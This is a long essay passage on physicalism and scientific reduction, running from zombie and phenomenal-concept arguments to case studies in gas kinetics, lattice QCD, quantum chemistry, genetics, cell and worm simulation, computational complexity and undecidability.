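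Kripke argued that physicalists can't explain away zombies by saying that we have misdescribed some other world. A substance could look and taste like water without being water, whereas anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So if we can conceive of a world physically like ours with no pain in it, we don't seem to have misdescribed a world in which people do feel pain. We could have misdescribed the imagined world's physics, if physics leaves out the hidden nature of matter, but this would lead to Russellian monism rather than ordinary physicalism.

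Some physicalists have used the same form of argument against dualism. Richard Brown asks us to conceive of "shombies", which are physically identical to us, have no nonphysical properties, and are conscious. If shombies are possible, then physical properties like ours are enough for consciousness, and zombies are impossible. So if whatever is conceivable is possible, zombies and shombies can't both be conceivable. A dualist can say that shombies aren't really conceivable, because nobody can see how physical properties alone would make a creature conscious. The physicalist can answer that failing to see how something could be true doesn't rule it out. The first step of the zombie argument therefore needs more support than the fact that zombies are easy to imagine.

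### Concepts of experience

Many a posteriori physicalists try to explain the gap by appealing to the special way we think about our own experiences. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls this perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, although he thinks it fails. Shea, in *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency*, defines a phenomenal concept as one that you can acquire only by having a certain kind of experience, and can then apply to yourself without inference. For example, when you feel angry, you can tell that you do without having to infer it from your expression in a mirror.

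Physicalists disagree about how phenomenal concepts work. Brian Loar compares them to the ability to recognize another cactus of the same kind without knowing anything about cacti. Others compare them to the word "now", because someone could know a whole train timetable without knowing what time it is now. Papineau thinks a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: —", where we fill the blank with the experience itself or an imaginative recreation of it.

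On any of these accounts, Mary gains a new concept when she leaves her room, not knowledge of a new kind of property. The concept gives her a second way of thinking about a brain state she had already studied. Reasoning alone cannot connect the two concepts, so she can imagine the brain state without the experience even if the state and the experience are identical.

Physicalists also need to explain why the gap still seems so wide to people who accept physicalism. Loar and Papineau say that thinking about an experience with a phenomenal concept is like having the experience, while thinking about neurons is not. Shea argues that psychological evidence counts against this contrast. He suggests instead that most people have very few ways of applying their phenomenal concepts, and proposes experiments to test this.

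Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can succeed. Let C be whatever features of these concepts are supposed to explain the gap:

1. Either we can conceive of creatures physically like us that lack C, or we can't.
2. If we can, then C has no transparent physical explanation, and there is a new gap between physics and C.
3. If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of have C too. But they don't share our situation. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she learns to sort red things from green ones, but she doesn't learn what it is like to see red, because for her it isn't like anything.
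4. So C either lacks a physical explanation or doesn't explain what Mary learned.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", it is referring to a brain state and so says something true. Chalmers answers with an imaginary debate between two zombies. One insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function, and the other denies it. The one who denies it does seem to be right. Murillo-Lara objects that zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a creature needs all our psychological attributes to share our situation, then it is no surprise that zombies don't share it, and they can't be used to test whether C explains it.

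Sasaki (2025), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*, defends an illusionist reply. Illusionists think that experience only seems to have the special qualities that make it puzzling. If they are right, neither Mary nor Zombie Mary has these qualities to learn about, so step 3 fails. But many people became a posteriori physicalists to accept physicalism without denying that experience is as it seems.

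The forum post *powerful qualities in type b physicalism* suggests that every property is both a quality and a disposition, so that the redness of a tomato is the same property as its tendency to reflect light of certain wavelengths. Phenomenal concepts would then look less like a special exception, because we would have two unconnected concepts of many properties, not just of experiences. But there would also be qualities throughout nature, even where nobody is conscious of them, and many physicalists would find this harder to believe than that phenomenal concepts are unusual.

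Yetter-Chappell uses phenomenal concepts to defend a priori physicalism instead. She describes a creature that knows all the physical facts, has phenomenal concepts, and has a brain wired so that she can immediately work out which experiences go with which physical states. Yetter-Chappell argues that this creature would know these truths a priori, so an ideal reasoner would face no gap. But the right wiring could also make someone believe, without looking, that Mars has two moons, and she wouldn't know this a priori even though it's true. The creature needs to see why a certain brain state must be painful, and it isn't obvious that wiring could let her see this.

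Chalmers's argument does not refute a posteriori physicalists. They can say that we, unlike zombies, have true beliefs about experience because our brain states are experiences, and that zombies are impossible anyway. But this answer relies on the identity that dualists dispute. Phenomenal concepts help to show that we should expect a gap in our understanding if physicalism is true. Since dualists expect a gap too, its existence may not be strong evidence for either side.

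### If nobody ever finds the deduction

Neither side thinks physicalism is false just because humans fail to deduce something. Chalmers and Jackson's standard is whether an ideal reasoner could deduce it. Unless we have some reason to think that more facts and more computing power wouldn't help, our failure to deduce the truths about consciousness isn't evidence that an ideal reasoner couldn't. The story about Mary is meant to provide that reason, because Mary already has all the physical facts.

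If even an ideal reasoner couldn't deduce the truths about consciousness from physical truths, physicalism is false by Chalmers and Jackson's standard. It could still be true by Block and Stalnaker's standard, but physicalists would have to argue that identifying experiences with brain states explains the correlations between them better than a dualist's laws do.

The argument about water is therefore only part of the case for requiring deduction. Even if a reasoner could deduce the truths about water, as Chalmers and Jackson claim, other necessary connections in nature might not be deducible. They argue that no other necessity is impossible to deduce, and that regularities we can't deduce from anything deeper are what we call basic laws. An a posteriori physicalist can reply that it would be just as odd if consciousness were the only thing in nature that needed extra basic laws of its own.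 If truths about consciousness can't be deduced from physical truths, then either consciousness involves a uniquely undeducible necessity or it alone needs its own basic laws.

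## How far actual reductions have got

Arguments about ideal reasoners don't show how much human scientists have derived. To judge a claimed reduction, we need to know what the scientists calculated and what they had to supply as input. Every derivation needs some input. Astronomers who calculate an orbit supply the planets' masses and starting positions, and nobody thinks this makes orbits irreducible. But when biologists measure how fast an enzyme works and put that number into a model of a cell, the measurement takes the place of a derivation from physics that nobody has done.

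### From colliding spheres to fluids

The best reduction, judged by its logic alone, is a mathematical proof about gases. Physicists describe a gas in three ways. Newton's laws describe the path of each molecule. The Boltzmann equation, from 1872, describes how many molecules are in each place with each velocity. The Euler and Navier-Stokes equations treat the gas as a continuous fluid. In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive the descriptions of the whole gas from the description of its molecules, as part of the sixth problem on his list of unsolved problems.

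Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert’s Sixth Problem*, connected all three descriptions. Their molecules are hard spheres that travel in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. The spheres move in a two- or three-dimensional box whose opposite sides are joined, so that a sphere leaving on the right comes back on the left. In three dimensions, the argument goes roughly like this:

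1. Pick the starting positions and velocities at random, almost independently of each other.
2. Write f(t, x, v) for the density of spheres at place x with velocity v at time t. If spheres that are about to collide are still independent, the rate of collisions depends only on the product of their densities, and f obeys the Boltzmann equation:

   ∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = gain − loss

The left side describes free motion. "Gain" counts the spheres that collisions knock into velocity v, and "loss" counts those knocked out of it.
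3. Show that the spheres stay nearly independent. They might not, because two spheres that have collided can meet again, perhaps after hitting others. The proof represents each history of collisions as a diagram and cuts the diagram into small pieces. Estimates for the pieces show that histories with many repeat meetings are very unlikely.
4. Let the number of spheres N grow to infinity while their diameter ε shrinks to zero, keeping Nε² fixed so that each sphere collides about as often as before. The share of spheres in any range of positions and velocities then approaches the share that the Boltzmann equation predicts.
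5. Let collisions become increasingly frequent. The Boltzmann equation then yields the fluid equations.

Oscar Lanford reached step 4 in 1975, but his proof held only for a small fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions, which in air is less than a billionth of a second. According to Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025), Lanford's proof broke down before most particles had collided even once. The new proof works for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution.

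The proof relies on idealizations, though not on measured numbers. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step to fluids assumes very smooth flows, which rules out shock waves. It adds that long-lasting, unique solutions to the Boltzmann equation are known only in special settings, such as a gas close to equilibrium.

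The limit in step 4 also makes the gas infinitely thin. In a box of volume 1, the spheres fill a fraction (π/6)Nε³ of the space. Since Nε² is fixed, this fraction shrinks to zero as ε does. Gao (2025), in *Comment on “Hilbert’s Sixth Problem”*, objects that the resulting equations therefore describe a rescaled gas and can't capture the properties of dense fluids. This is a good objection if the proof is supposed to cover water, where the molecules fill more than a third of the space. Bodineau and colleagues agree that a derivation that doesn't assume low density is far from understood. But the objection is much weaker for air, where the molecules fill less than a tenth of one percent of the space.

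Real molecules are not hard spheres either. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) extended the Boltzmann step to particles that repel each other at short range. Such collisions take time, so a third particle can arrive before the first two have separated, and a few particles can collide any number of times in quick succession. The proof treats the whole cluster as a single event. A preprint that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves a similar result in three dimensions for a class of forces that can include attraction, as the forces between real molecules do. Forces that weaken with distance but never reach zero are more realistic still, and Bodineau and colleagues described the problem of deriving the equation for them as fully open.

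### The second law of thermodynamics

The Boltzmann equation implies that a gas's entropy never falls. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit the gas's overall description. But Newton's laws work equally well in reverse. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if we reversed every molecule's velocity, the molecules would retrace their paths and the gas's entropy would fall. It therefore seems impossible to derive the Boltzmann equation from Newton's laws.

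The derivation avoids Loschmidt's objection because step 1 chooses the starting state at random. After we reverse the velocities, the molecules are no longer independent, because they are moving in exactly the way needed to undo their earlier collisions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them. A random choice is extremely unlikely to produce such an arrangement.

The proof explains why entropy rises after a random start, which is only part of the second law, though Quanta Magazine describes it as a rigorous resolution of this old paradox. Suppose we find a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water and assume that its molecules are in a random arrangement compatible with what we see. The proof's reasoning suggests that the cube will be smaller in ten minutes. But Newton's laws don't distinguish past from future, so the same reasoning suggests that the cube was also smaller ten minutes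 ago and grew by chance out of lukewarm water, when in fact it was larger.

To describe the past correctly, physicists have to add the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert called this assumption the Past Hypothesis in 2000. Roger Penrose estimated the chance of picking such a state at random as about 1 in 10^(10^123).

The second law therefore doesn't follow from mechanics alone. But the Past Hypothesis is a claim about the physical condition of the early universe, so it resembles an astronomer's claim about where a planet started. It would be suspicious if our only reason to believe it were that we need it to derive the second law. Cosmologists have some independent evidence for it. The oldest light we can see shows that matter was spread very evenly, which is an unusual, low-entropy condition for matter that gravity can pull into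 clumps. Physicists still disagree about how to define entropy when gravity matters, so I would count this as a partial reduction.

### Protons and nuclei from quarks

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks bound together by gluons, as described by quantum chromodynamics (QCD). Inside a proton the force is too strong for physicists' usual approximations, so they replace space and time with a grid of points. They average over a large sample of possible quark and gluon fields, then repeat the calculation on finer grids to estimate the result for continuous space and time.

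Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, used this method for hadrons, the particles made of quarks. They used the measured masses of the pion, the kaon and the Xi to set the quark masses and the overall scale, then calculated nine other hadron masses, all of which agreed with experiment. For the nucleon (the average of the proton and the neutron) they got 936 MeV, with a statistical error of 25 and a systematic error of 22, compared with a measured value of 939. About 95 percent of this mass comes from the energy of the confined quarks and gluons, so the calculation explains most of the mass of ordinary matter.

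By November 2026 the error was down to about 11 MeV, or just over 1 percent. Ishikawa, Ishizuka and colleagues (2026), in *2+1 flavor light hadron spectrum with PACS10 configurations*, used three grids, the finest with 256 points in each of four dimensions, or about 4.3 billion in all. They again took the masses of the pion, the kaon and the Xi as inputs. Their calculation treats up and down quarks as equally heavy and leaves out electric charge, so they first had to decide what the three masses would be under those assumptions. Two conventions for this gave nucleon masses of 939.2 and 948.7 MeV.

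A calculation with these simplifications can't explain why neutrons are heavier than protons. The difference is only 0.14 percent of their mass, but if it were less than about a third of its actual size, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons. *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference* (Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues, 2014) included electromagnetism and gave the up and down quarks different masses. In this calculation, the difference between the quark masses made the neutron 2.52 MeV heavier than the proton, and electromagnetism reduced that gap by 1.00 MeV. The total was 1.51 MeV, with an error of about 0.3 MeV, and the measured value is 1.29 MeV.

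These derivations are impressive but far less precise than experiments. *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of hadron masses and scattering phase shifts* (2026) says that lattice calculations will not compete with measurements of the nucleon's mass in the foreseeable future.

Nuclei are harder. The simplest compound nucleus, the deuteron, is one proton bound to one neutron. Its binding energy is only 2.2 MeV, about 0.1 percent of its mass, so calculating the mass to within 1 percent isn't enough to show whether the nucleus holds together. Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues (2026), in *Quark-mass dependence of two-nucleon scattering*, calculated how two nucleons would scatter if the pion had a mass of about 200 or 280 MeV instead of 135. They used measured values at the real pion mass to connect these results with our world, and estimate that the deuteron would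 not hold together if the pion's mass were above about 220 MeV. They show how the deuteron depends on the quark masses, but they take its existence in our world for granted.

*Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD* (2026) presents calculated masses for the deuteron, helium-3 and helium-4 at pion masses from 140 to 700 MeV. Physicists have begun to calculate the masses of the lightest nuclei using quark masses near their real values, but nobody has derived a carbon nucleus from QCD.

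### Molecules from the Schrödinger equation

Chemists get much better precision for the hydrogen molecule. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated that splitting it takes more energy than Gerhard Herzberg had measured, by about one part in 10,000. Herzberg repeated the experiment, and his new result, published in 1970, agreed with the calculation. By 2019 theory and experiment agreed to within one part in a billion. The theorists solved the Schrödinger equation and added small corrections from relativity and quantum electrodynamics. Their inputs were physical constants, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's.

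Hendry objected that chemists put the positions of the nuclei into their calculations by hand. This is no longer true for the hydrogen molecule, because the most precise calculations treat both nuclei as moving quantum particles. For larger molecules, chemists hold the nuclei still but don't have to know the right positions in advance. They calculate the energy for many arrangements and look for those where any small shift would raise it. For the atoms in Hendry's example, they find one such arrangement with the shape of ethanol and another with the shape of dimethyl ether. So the theory gives the bond lengths and angles, while the chemist assumes that the nuclei have definite positions and specifies which substance is in the flask.

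In 2011 Edit Mátyus and colleagues tested that assumption by solving the Schrödinger equation for two identical charged particles and a third of opposite charge, without holding any of them still. They varied the masses. When the identical particles are light, like the two electrons around a proton, they form a cloud that is densest in the middle. When they are heavy, like two protons sharing an electron, they are most likely to be found at a certain distance from the centre, so their positions form a hollow shell. The calculation produces this distance without assuming it, but it doesn't give the molecule a particular orientation, because the shell is round.

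The dispute over reducing molecular structure to physics looks different for different features of a molecule. Chemists can derive the distances between nuclei for the simplest molecules, and for others they use an approximation that works very well. The direction in which a molecule points, and whether its atoms form ethanol or ether, depend on its history and surroundings. Physicists still disagree about exactly how the surroundings give a quantum system a definite shape, but this is part of a general problem in quantum mechanics rather than one specific to chemistry.

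### Mendel's peas

In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported that a cross between hybrid pea plants had given 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. This happens because each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one at random. If R makes seeds round and r makes them wrinkled, the combinations RR, Rr, rR and rr are equally likely, and only rr gives a wrinkled seed.

Molecular biologists can now explain what R and r are. In 1990 Madan Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that R is a gene for an enzyme that helps to make starch, and that r is the same gene with about 800 extra letters of DNA, which stop the enzyme from working. A seed with two copies of r contains less starch and more sugar, so it takes up more water as it grows, then shrinks and wrinkles when it dries. One copy of R makes enough of the enzyme to prevent this, which is why R is dominant. In 2025 geneticists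 identified the genes behind the last three of the seven traits that Mendel studied.

Philosophers have argued about whether molecular biology has reduced Mendelian genetics. David Hull pointed out in the 1970s that many different molecular mechanisms can make a gene dominant, so no single molecular description matches "dominant". Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that Mendel's 3:1 ratio depends on how chromosomes pair up and separate when a plant makes pollen and eggs, and that describing the molecules would add nothing to this explanation.

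Kitcher seems right about the ratio, since it would be the same if chromosomes were made of something else but still separated in the same way. But the separation could still have a molecular explanation, and Mendel's theory was about more than the ratio. Why r makes a pea wrinkle is a question about molecules. Biologists have also had to correct Mendel, since genes close together on a chromosome aren't inherited independently. Schaffner's account of reduction allows for such corrections.

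A more serious limitation is that biologists found out what the enzyme does and how chromosomes move by experiment, rather than by calculating either from the Schrödinger equation. They have explained Mendel's results by describing a mechanism with chemical parts, but they have not derived those results from physics.

### A simulated cell

JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 493 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes that its ancestor could do without. In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues published a computer model of this cell. It tracks how the cell takes in food, copies its DNA and makes proteins, and it represents many reactions as chance events with certain average rates. One version divided the cell into small cubes and followed molecules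 from cube to cube, but it covered only 20 minutes. Another covered a full growth cycle of about 105 minutes but did not track the molecules' positions.

A version the group released in 2025 simulates the whole cell cycle in space and time, including division into two daughter cells. It gives roughly the right doubling time and realistic numbers of ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Because the reactions are random, each simulated cell is slightly different.

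The model is an achievement because the group didn't give it the length of the cycle as an input. But it relies mostly on measurements. The group supplied the number of copies of each protein, the positions of ribosomes in microscope images, and reaction rates, some of which came from other organisms. They also used microscope images to constrain how the cell changes shape. The genome contains many genes whose function nobody knows, so the model can't include what their products do.

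The model also contains no atoms. In 2023 Jan Stevens and colleagues described how to build a model of the same cell from more than 550 million particles, which represent over six billion atoms. This is much closer to physics, but it provides a starting arrangement for a simulation, not a simulation of the cell's life. Biologists can currently simulate the whole cell cycle or model the cell in near-atomic detail, but not both at once.

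### A worm with 302 neurons

The adult hermaphrodite of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, which they had spent years tracing through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. Forty years later, nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from the map.

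One reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Another is that neurons communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what models based on the map predicted. In mutant worms that can't release some of these chemicals, part of the signalling absent from the map disappeared, so signals also travel outside the wiring.

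In 2024 a group in Beijing published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons, connected to a simulated body in simulated fluid. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a zigzag, much as a real one does. But the group adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model also cannot learn, whereas a real worm can learn to avoid bacteria that have made it ill. Nor does the model switch between exploring and staying put for minutes at a time, as real worms do.

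### Would a chain of reductions count?

| Case | What scientists derived | What they supplied | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin gases | Boltzmann and fluid equations | Idealized molecules, a random start, smooth flow | Proof in a limit |
| Second law | Rising entropy | The same, plus a low-entropy past | Partial derivation |
| Hadrons | Nine masses in the 2009 paper | Three measured masses | Calculation, now good to about 1 percent for the nucleon |
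| Hydrogen molecule | Energy needed to split it | Physical constants | Calculation, good to one part in a billion |
| Larger molecules | Shapes and energies | Constants, nuclei held still, which substance it is | Approximate calculation |
| Mendel's peas | The 3:1 ratio and the cause of wrinkling | Observed behaviour of chromosomes and enzymes | Mechanism, not derived from physics |
| Minimal cell | Doubling time, variation between cells | Protein counts, reaction rates, images | Simulation from measurements |
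| Worm | Some crawling | Wiring map, fitted connection strengths | Simulation of a few behaviours |

Most of these successes connect one level with the next, and no derivation goes all the way from quantum fields to an organism. Towards the bottom of the table, scientists rely less on physical constants and more on measurements of the system they want to explain.

Butterfield thinks reduction, at least in an approximate sense, is widespread within physics and even between physics and other sciences. The cases of gases, hadrons and molecules support this. The biological cases support it only if a mechanism with measured parts counts as an approximate reduction, which is a looser standard than Butterfield's own definition of reduction as deduction.

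A complete derivation could be a chain of reductions between neighbouring levels. If chemistry follows from physics together with some bridge laws, and biology follows from chemistry together with some more, then biology follows from physics together with both sets of bridge laws. The chain would therefore count as a reduction to physics in Nagel's sense. Someone might still prefer the biologist's explanation, as Putnam preferred the one about the peg and the hole, but that wouldn't show that no such chain exists.

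A chain of reductions works only if each one starts from what the one before it establishes, and at present many don't. The proof about gases starts with particles that obey Newton's laws and affect each other only at short range, but quantum chemists find that molecules attract each other weakly even at long distances. Even if both results are excellent, the proof does not yet start from what quantum chemists have found.

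Errors also have to stay small from one reduction to the next, as they sometimes do. The hydrogen calculation uses the measured mass of the proton. If chemists instead used a value from QCD that was wrong by 1 percent, the calculated energy needed to split the molecule would change by only about 0.03 percent, because the proton's mass mainly affects how the nuclei vibrate. The result would be far less accurate, but still good enough for most chemistry.

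Small errors in calculated energies become large errors in reaction rates, because a rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. Chemists usually consider a calculated energy good if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the true value, but at room temperature an error of that size changes the rate by a factor of about five. A simulated cell with hundreds of such errors might not divide at all, so biologists have good reason to measure rates even when chemists could calculate them.

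Butterfield describes a further condition, which he calls meshing. A higher-level description lumps together many microscopic states. The two levels mesh if states that start out lumped together stay lumped together, so that we can predict the higher-level future without knowing the microscopic details. This is true of almost all microscopic states of a gas, and Loschmidt's reversed gas is one of the rare exceptions. Where levels mesh, someone working on the next link can ignore the details of the last one. In the worm, two nervous systems with the same wiring map can behave differently, so the map alone is not a description that meshes. Biologists may find one that does by adding connection strengths and the drifting chemicals.

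Whether a finished chain of explanations would be a reduction to physics depends mostly on its inputs. Quark masses and the low-entropy past could remain inputs permanently, since they are physical facts. An enzyme's measured rate would have to be replaced with a rate calculated from the enzyme's atoms, because it is one of the facts the chain is supposed to explain. Physicists have already made this kind of replacement for the mass of the proton, which was a measured input to chemistry long before anyone could calculate it from quarks with controlled errors.

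## Whether some reductions are impossible to finish

Biologists may one day calculate an enzyme's rate from its atoms, but some physicists and philosophers think other reductions can never be finished. A derivation could be impossible to finish because it takes too much computation, because it depends on details nobody can measure, because no algorithm gives the answer, or because no human could understand it. Faster computers would help only with the first obstacle.

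### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same basic laws control all ordinary matter, including our brains, but denied that anyone could therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He called the view he accepted "reductionism". Hu notes that metaphysicians call it "microphysicalism", the view that everything consists of subatomic matter and behaves as subatomic laws require. So Anderson's "reductionism" doesn't imply that anyone can derive chemistry from physics.

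Anderson's first example was ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen can tunnel through to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A state that doesn't change over time has to be an equal mixture of both pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often, and a sugar molecule never does. Large molecules stay lopsided even though the laws treat left and right alike. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without first picturing a pyramid.

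He also pointed out that for 30 years before physicists explained superconductivity, they knew every law they needed to explain it. This is good evidence that knowing the laws isn't enough to see what follows from them. But they did find the explanation, so the delay doesn't show that superconductivity fails to follow from the laws.

*Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* makes the related point that obeying a law is different from being determined by it. For example, living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, although the laws of physics allow right-handed ones just as well. Physicalists can agree, because they count both the laws and the history of life among the physical facts.

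Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything* (2000), go further than Anderson. They write down the quantum equation that governs air, rocks and people, and say that no computer will ever solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. They add that physicists are wrong to expect a deductive link between this equation and certain large-scale effects, because "there is no link". One such effect is the quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical conductance of a thin, cold layer in a strong magnetic field takes values that are exact multiples of a constant, even in impure samples. Laughlin and Pines argue that approximate calculations can't predict exact results, and that the effect would remain even if the underlying equation were different.

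Neither argument shows that the link is missing. Physicists can often prove an exact result without solving the equation. For instance, energy is exactly conserved in any system whose laws don't change over time, however many particles it contains. In 2015 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis published a proof that the Hall conductance takes these special values in a broad class of models of interacting electrons, with an error that shrinks rapidly as the system grows. An effect that would survive a change in the microscopic laws can still follow from the laws we have. Putnam's peg would fail to fit the round hole whether it was wood or steel, but the properties of wood are enough to explain why a wooden one fails.

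Laughlin and Pines are more persuasive about discovery. They say someone locked in a room with the equation and no experiments would never work out how superconductors behave. That may well be true, but a person can need an experiment to think of a result that she could then derive from the equation.

### The cost of a quantum calculation

The equation is hard to solve because of the way quantum descriptions grow. A particle with two states, up and down, needs two numbers, one for each. Two particles need four numbers, for ↑↑, ↑↓, ↓↑ and ↓↓, and each further particle doubles the total:

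k particles need 2ᵏ numbers

Ten particles need 1,024 numbers, and 50 need about 10¹⁵. Three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists usually avoid storing all these numbers. In density functional theory, they work with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes far less memory. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed that this is enough, in principle, to find the lowest energy E₀ of any collection of electrons:

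E₀ = minimum over densities ρ of [energy of ρ in the outside field + F(ρ)]

The function F is the same for every atom, molecule and solid. If chemists could compute it quickly and accurately, they could avoid the doubling. At present they use approximations to F.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, show that a fast and accurate method for computing F probably doesn't exist. They start from a problem about a grid of quantum particles that was already known to be among the hardest in a class called QMA. A problem is in QMA if a quantum computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes", even if finding the proof is hard. They then replace each interaction on the grid with a simpler one that passes through an extra particle, which a strong magnetic field holds almost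 fixed. After several such replacements, they reach the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when they share one. The magnetic field at each site encodes the original problem. A fast method for computing F would make it possible to find the lowest energy of this model quickly, and so to solve every problem in QMA quickly.

The result depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe but no one has proved. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly, such as large sudoku puzzles, and P ≠ NP means that an ordinary computer can't solve some of these problems quickly. QMA includes NP, so if P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can compute F quickly. To rule out quantum computers as well, we must also assume that they can't quickly solve everything in QMA.

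"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made the stronger claim that the time needed to solve an NP problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, and Anthropic's is entitled *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show that a calculation in chemistry must take exponential time therefore fail, but Schuch and Verstraete's result doesn't depend on it. A method that beats exponential time can also still be too slow to be practical. One that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

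Even if P ≠ NP, the theorem concerns the worst cases. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) stresses that such results don't show how close the problems that interest chemists are to the hard ones. Schuch and Verstraete themselves say density functional theory is highly successful, because chemists rarely need the accuracy the theorem concerns. Their proof also relies on a magnetic field that varies from site to site, and few molecules are in such a field. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) needs no such field, but encodes the hard problem in an unusual choice of orbitals, the functions chemists use to describe where electrons can be.

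The worst cases may also matter little to how real materials behave. If a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical process, as many physicists believe, then a cooling material can't reliably reach its lowest-energy state when a quantum computer couldn't find it. The material would get stuck in some other arrangement, as glass does, and a physicist predicting its behaviour would have to calculate something other than the lowest-energy state.

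Human scientists will probably never finish some derivations, even if every step is routine, though an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory could.

### Details that nobody can measure

Other calculations fail because of errors in their inputs. In 1889 Henri Poincaré showed that even the motion of three bodies, such as the Sun, Earth and Moon, has no general solution of the kind that astronomers have for two. *From digital hype to analogue reality* uses this example to show how limited exact methods are. Karl Sundman did find an exact solution in 1912, an infinite series, but it converges so slowly that astronomers don't use it. Instead, they calculate the orbits step by step, which works well until small errors in the starting positions grow large.

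In a gas, the errors grow very quickly. A molecule in air travels about 200 times its own width between collisions. If we have its direction slightly wrong, we also mispredict where it hits the next molecule, and the error in its direction grows roughly 200-fold. An initial error of one part in 10²⁰ makes our prediction worthless after about nine collisions, which take little more than a billionth of a second.

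This is chaos, the rapid growth of small differences in a system's starting state. It limits prediction, but it is a weak objection to reduction. Newton's laws and the exact starting state still determine where each molecule goes; we just lack the data. We also don't need that data to derive the behaviour of the gas as a whole. The proof that connects colliding spheres with the Boltzmann equation uses a random starting state for the spheres, not the state of any particular gas. In quantum mechanics a molecule doesn't have an exact position and velocity, but physicists can still derive probabilities.

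### A lattice that contains a computer

Some questions have no general method for finding the answer, even with exact data and unlimited time. Alan Turing proved this about computer programs in 1936. Suppose that a program H could determine whether any given program eventually halts. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. Turing's result covers every possible algorithm, because he described a simple machine, now called a Turing machine, that can carry out any of them.

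Physicists can design hypothetical physical systems that have the same problem. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) traces the first properly formulated undecidability result about physics to 1986. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle whose path between curved mirrors simulates a computer. Even if we knew exactly where the particle started, we would have no general method for predicting whether it ever reaches a certain region, so this problem differs from chaos. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the recent interest to quantum information.

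The best-known result is about the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the sample, and gapless if the possible energies above the lowest form a continuous range. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on which it is. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, prove that no algorithm can always tell. They design a flat square lattice of particles, with forces only between neighbours:

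1. They choose the forces so that the lowest-energy state of a row of particles is a record of a whole computation. Richard Feynman had suggested how to do this. If |ψₜ⟩ is the state of a Turing machine after t steps, the row is in a superposition of all T stages:

   (1/√T) Σₜ |t⟩|ψₜ⟩

2. They put the machine's input, a whole number n, into the forces. One of the numbers that specify the forces has the binary digits of n, and the first part of the computation reads them off. The same types of particle therefore work for every input.
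3. They add a little energy if the machine halts. On a single row this isn't enough, because the extra energy shrinks to nothing as the row gets longer.
4. They use the second dimension to run many copies. Further forces arrange the particles in a pattern, discovered by Raphael Robinson, that contains squares of larger and larger sizes and never repeats. One copy of the machine runs along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds energy, and the total grows without limit as the lattice grows. If the machine never halts, the lowest energy stays at or below zero, after a small correction.
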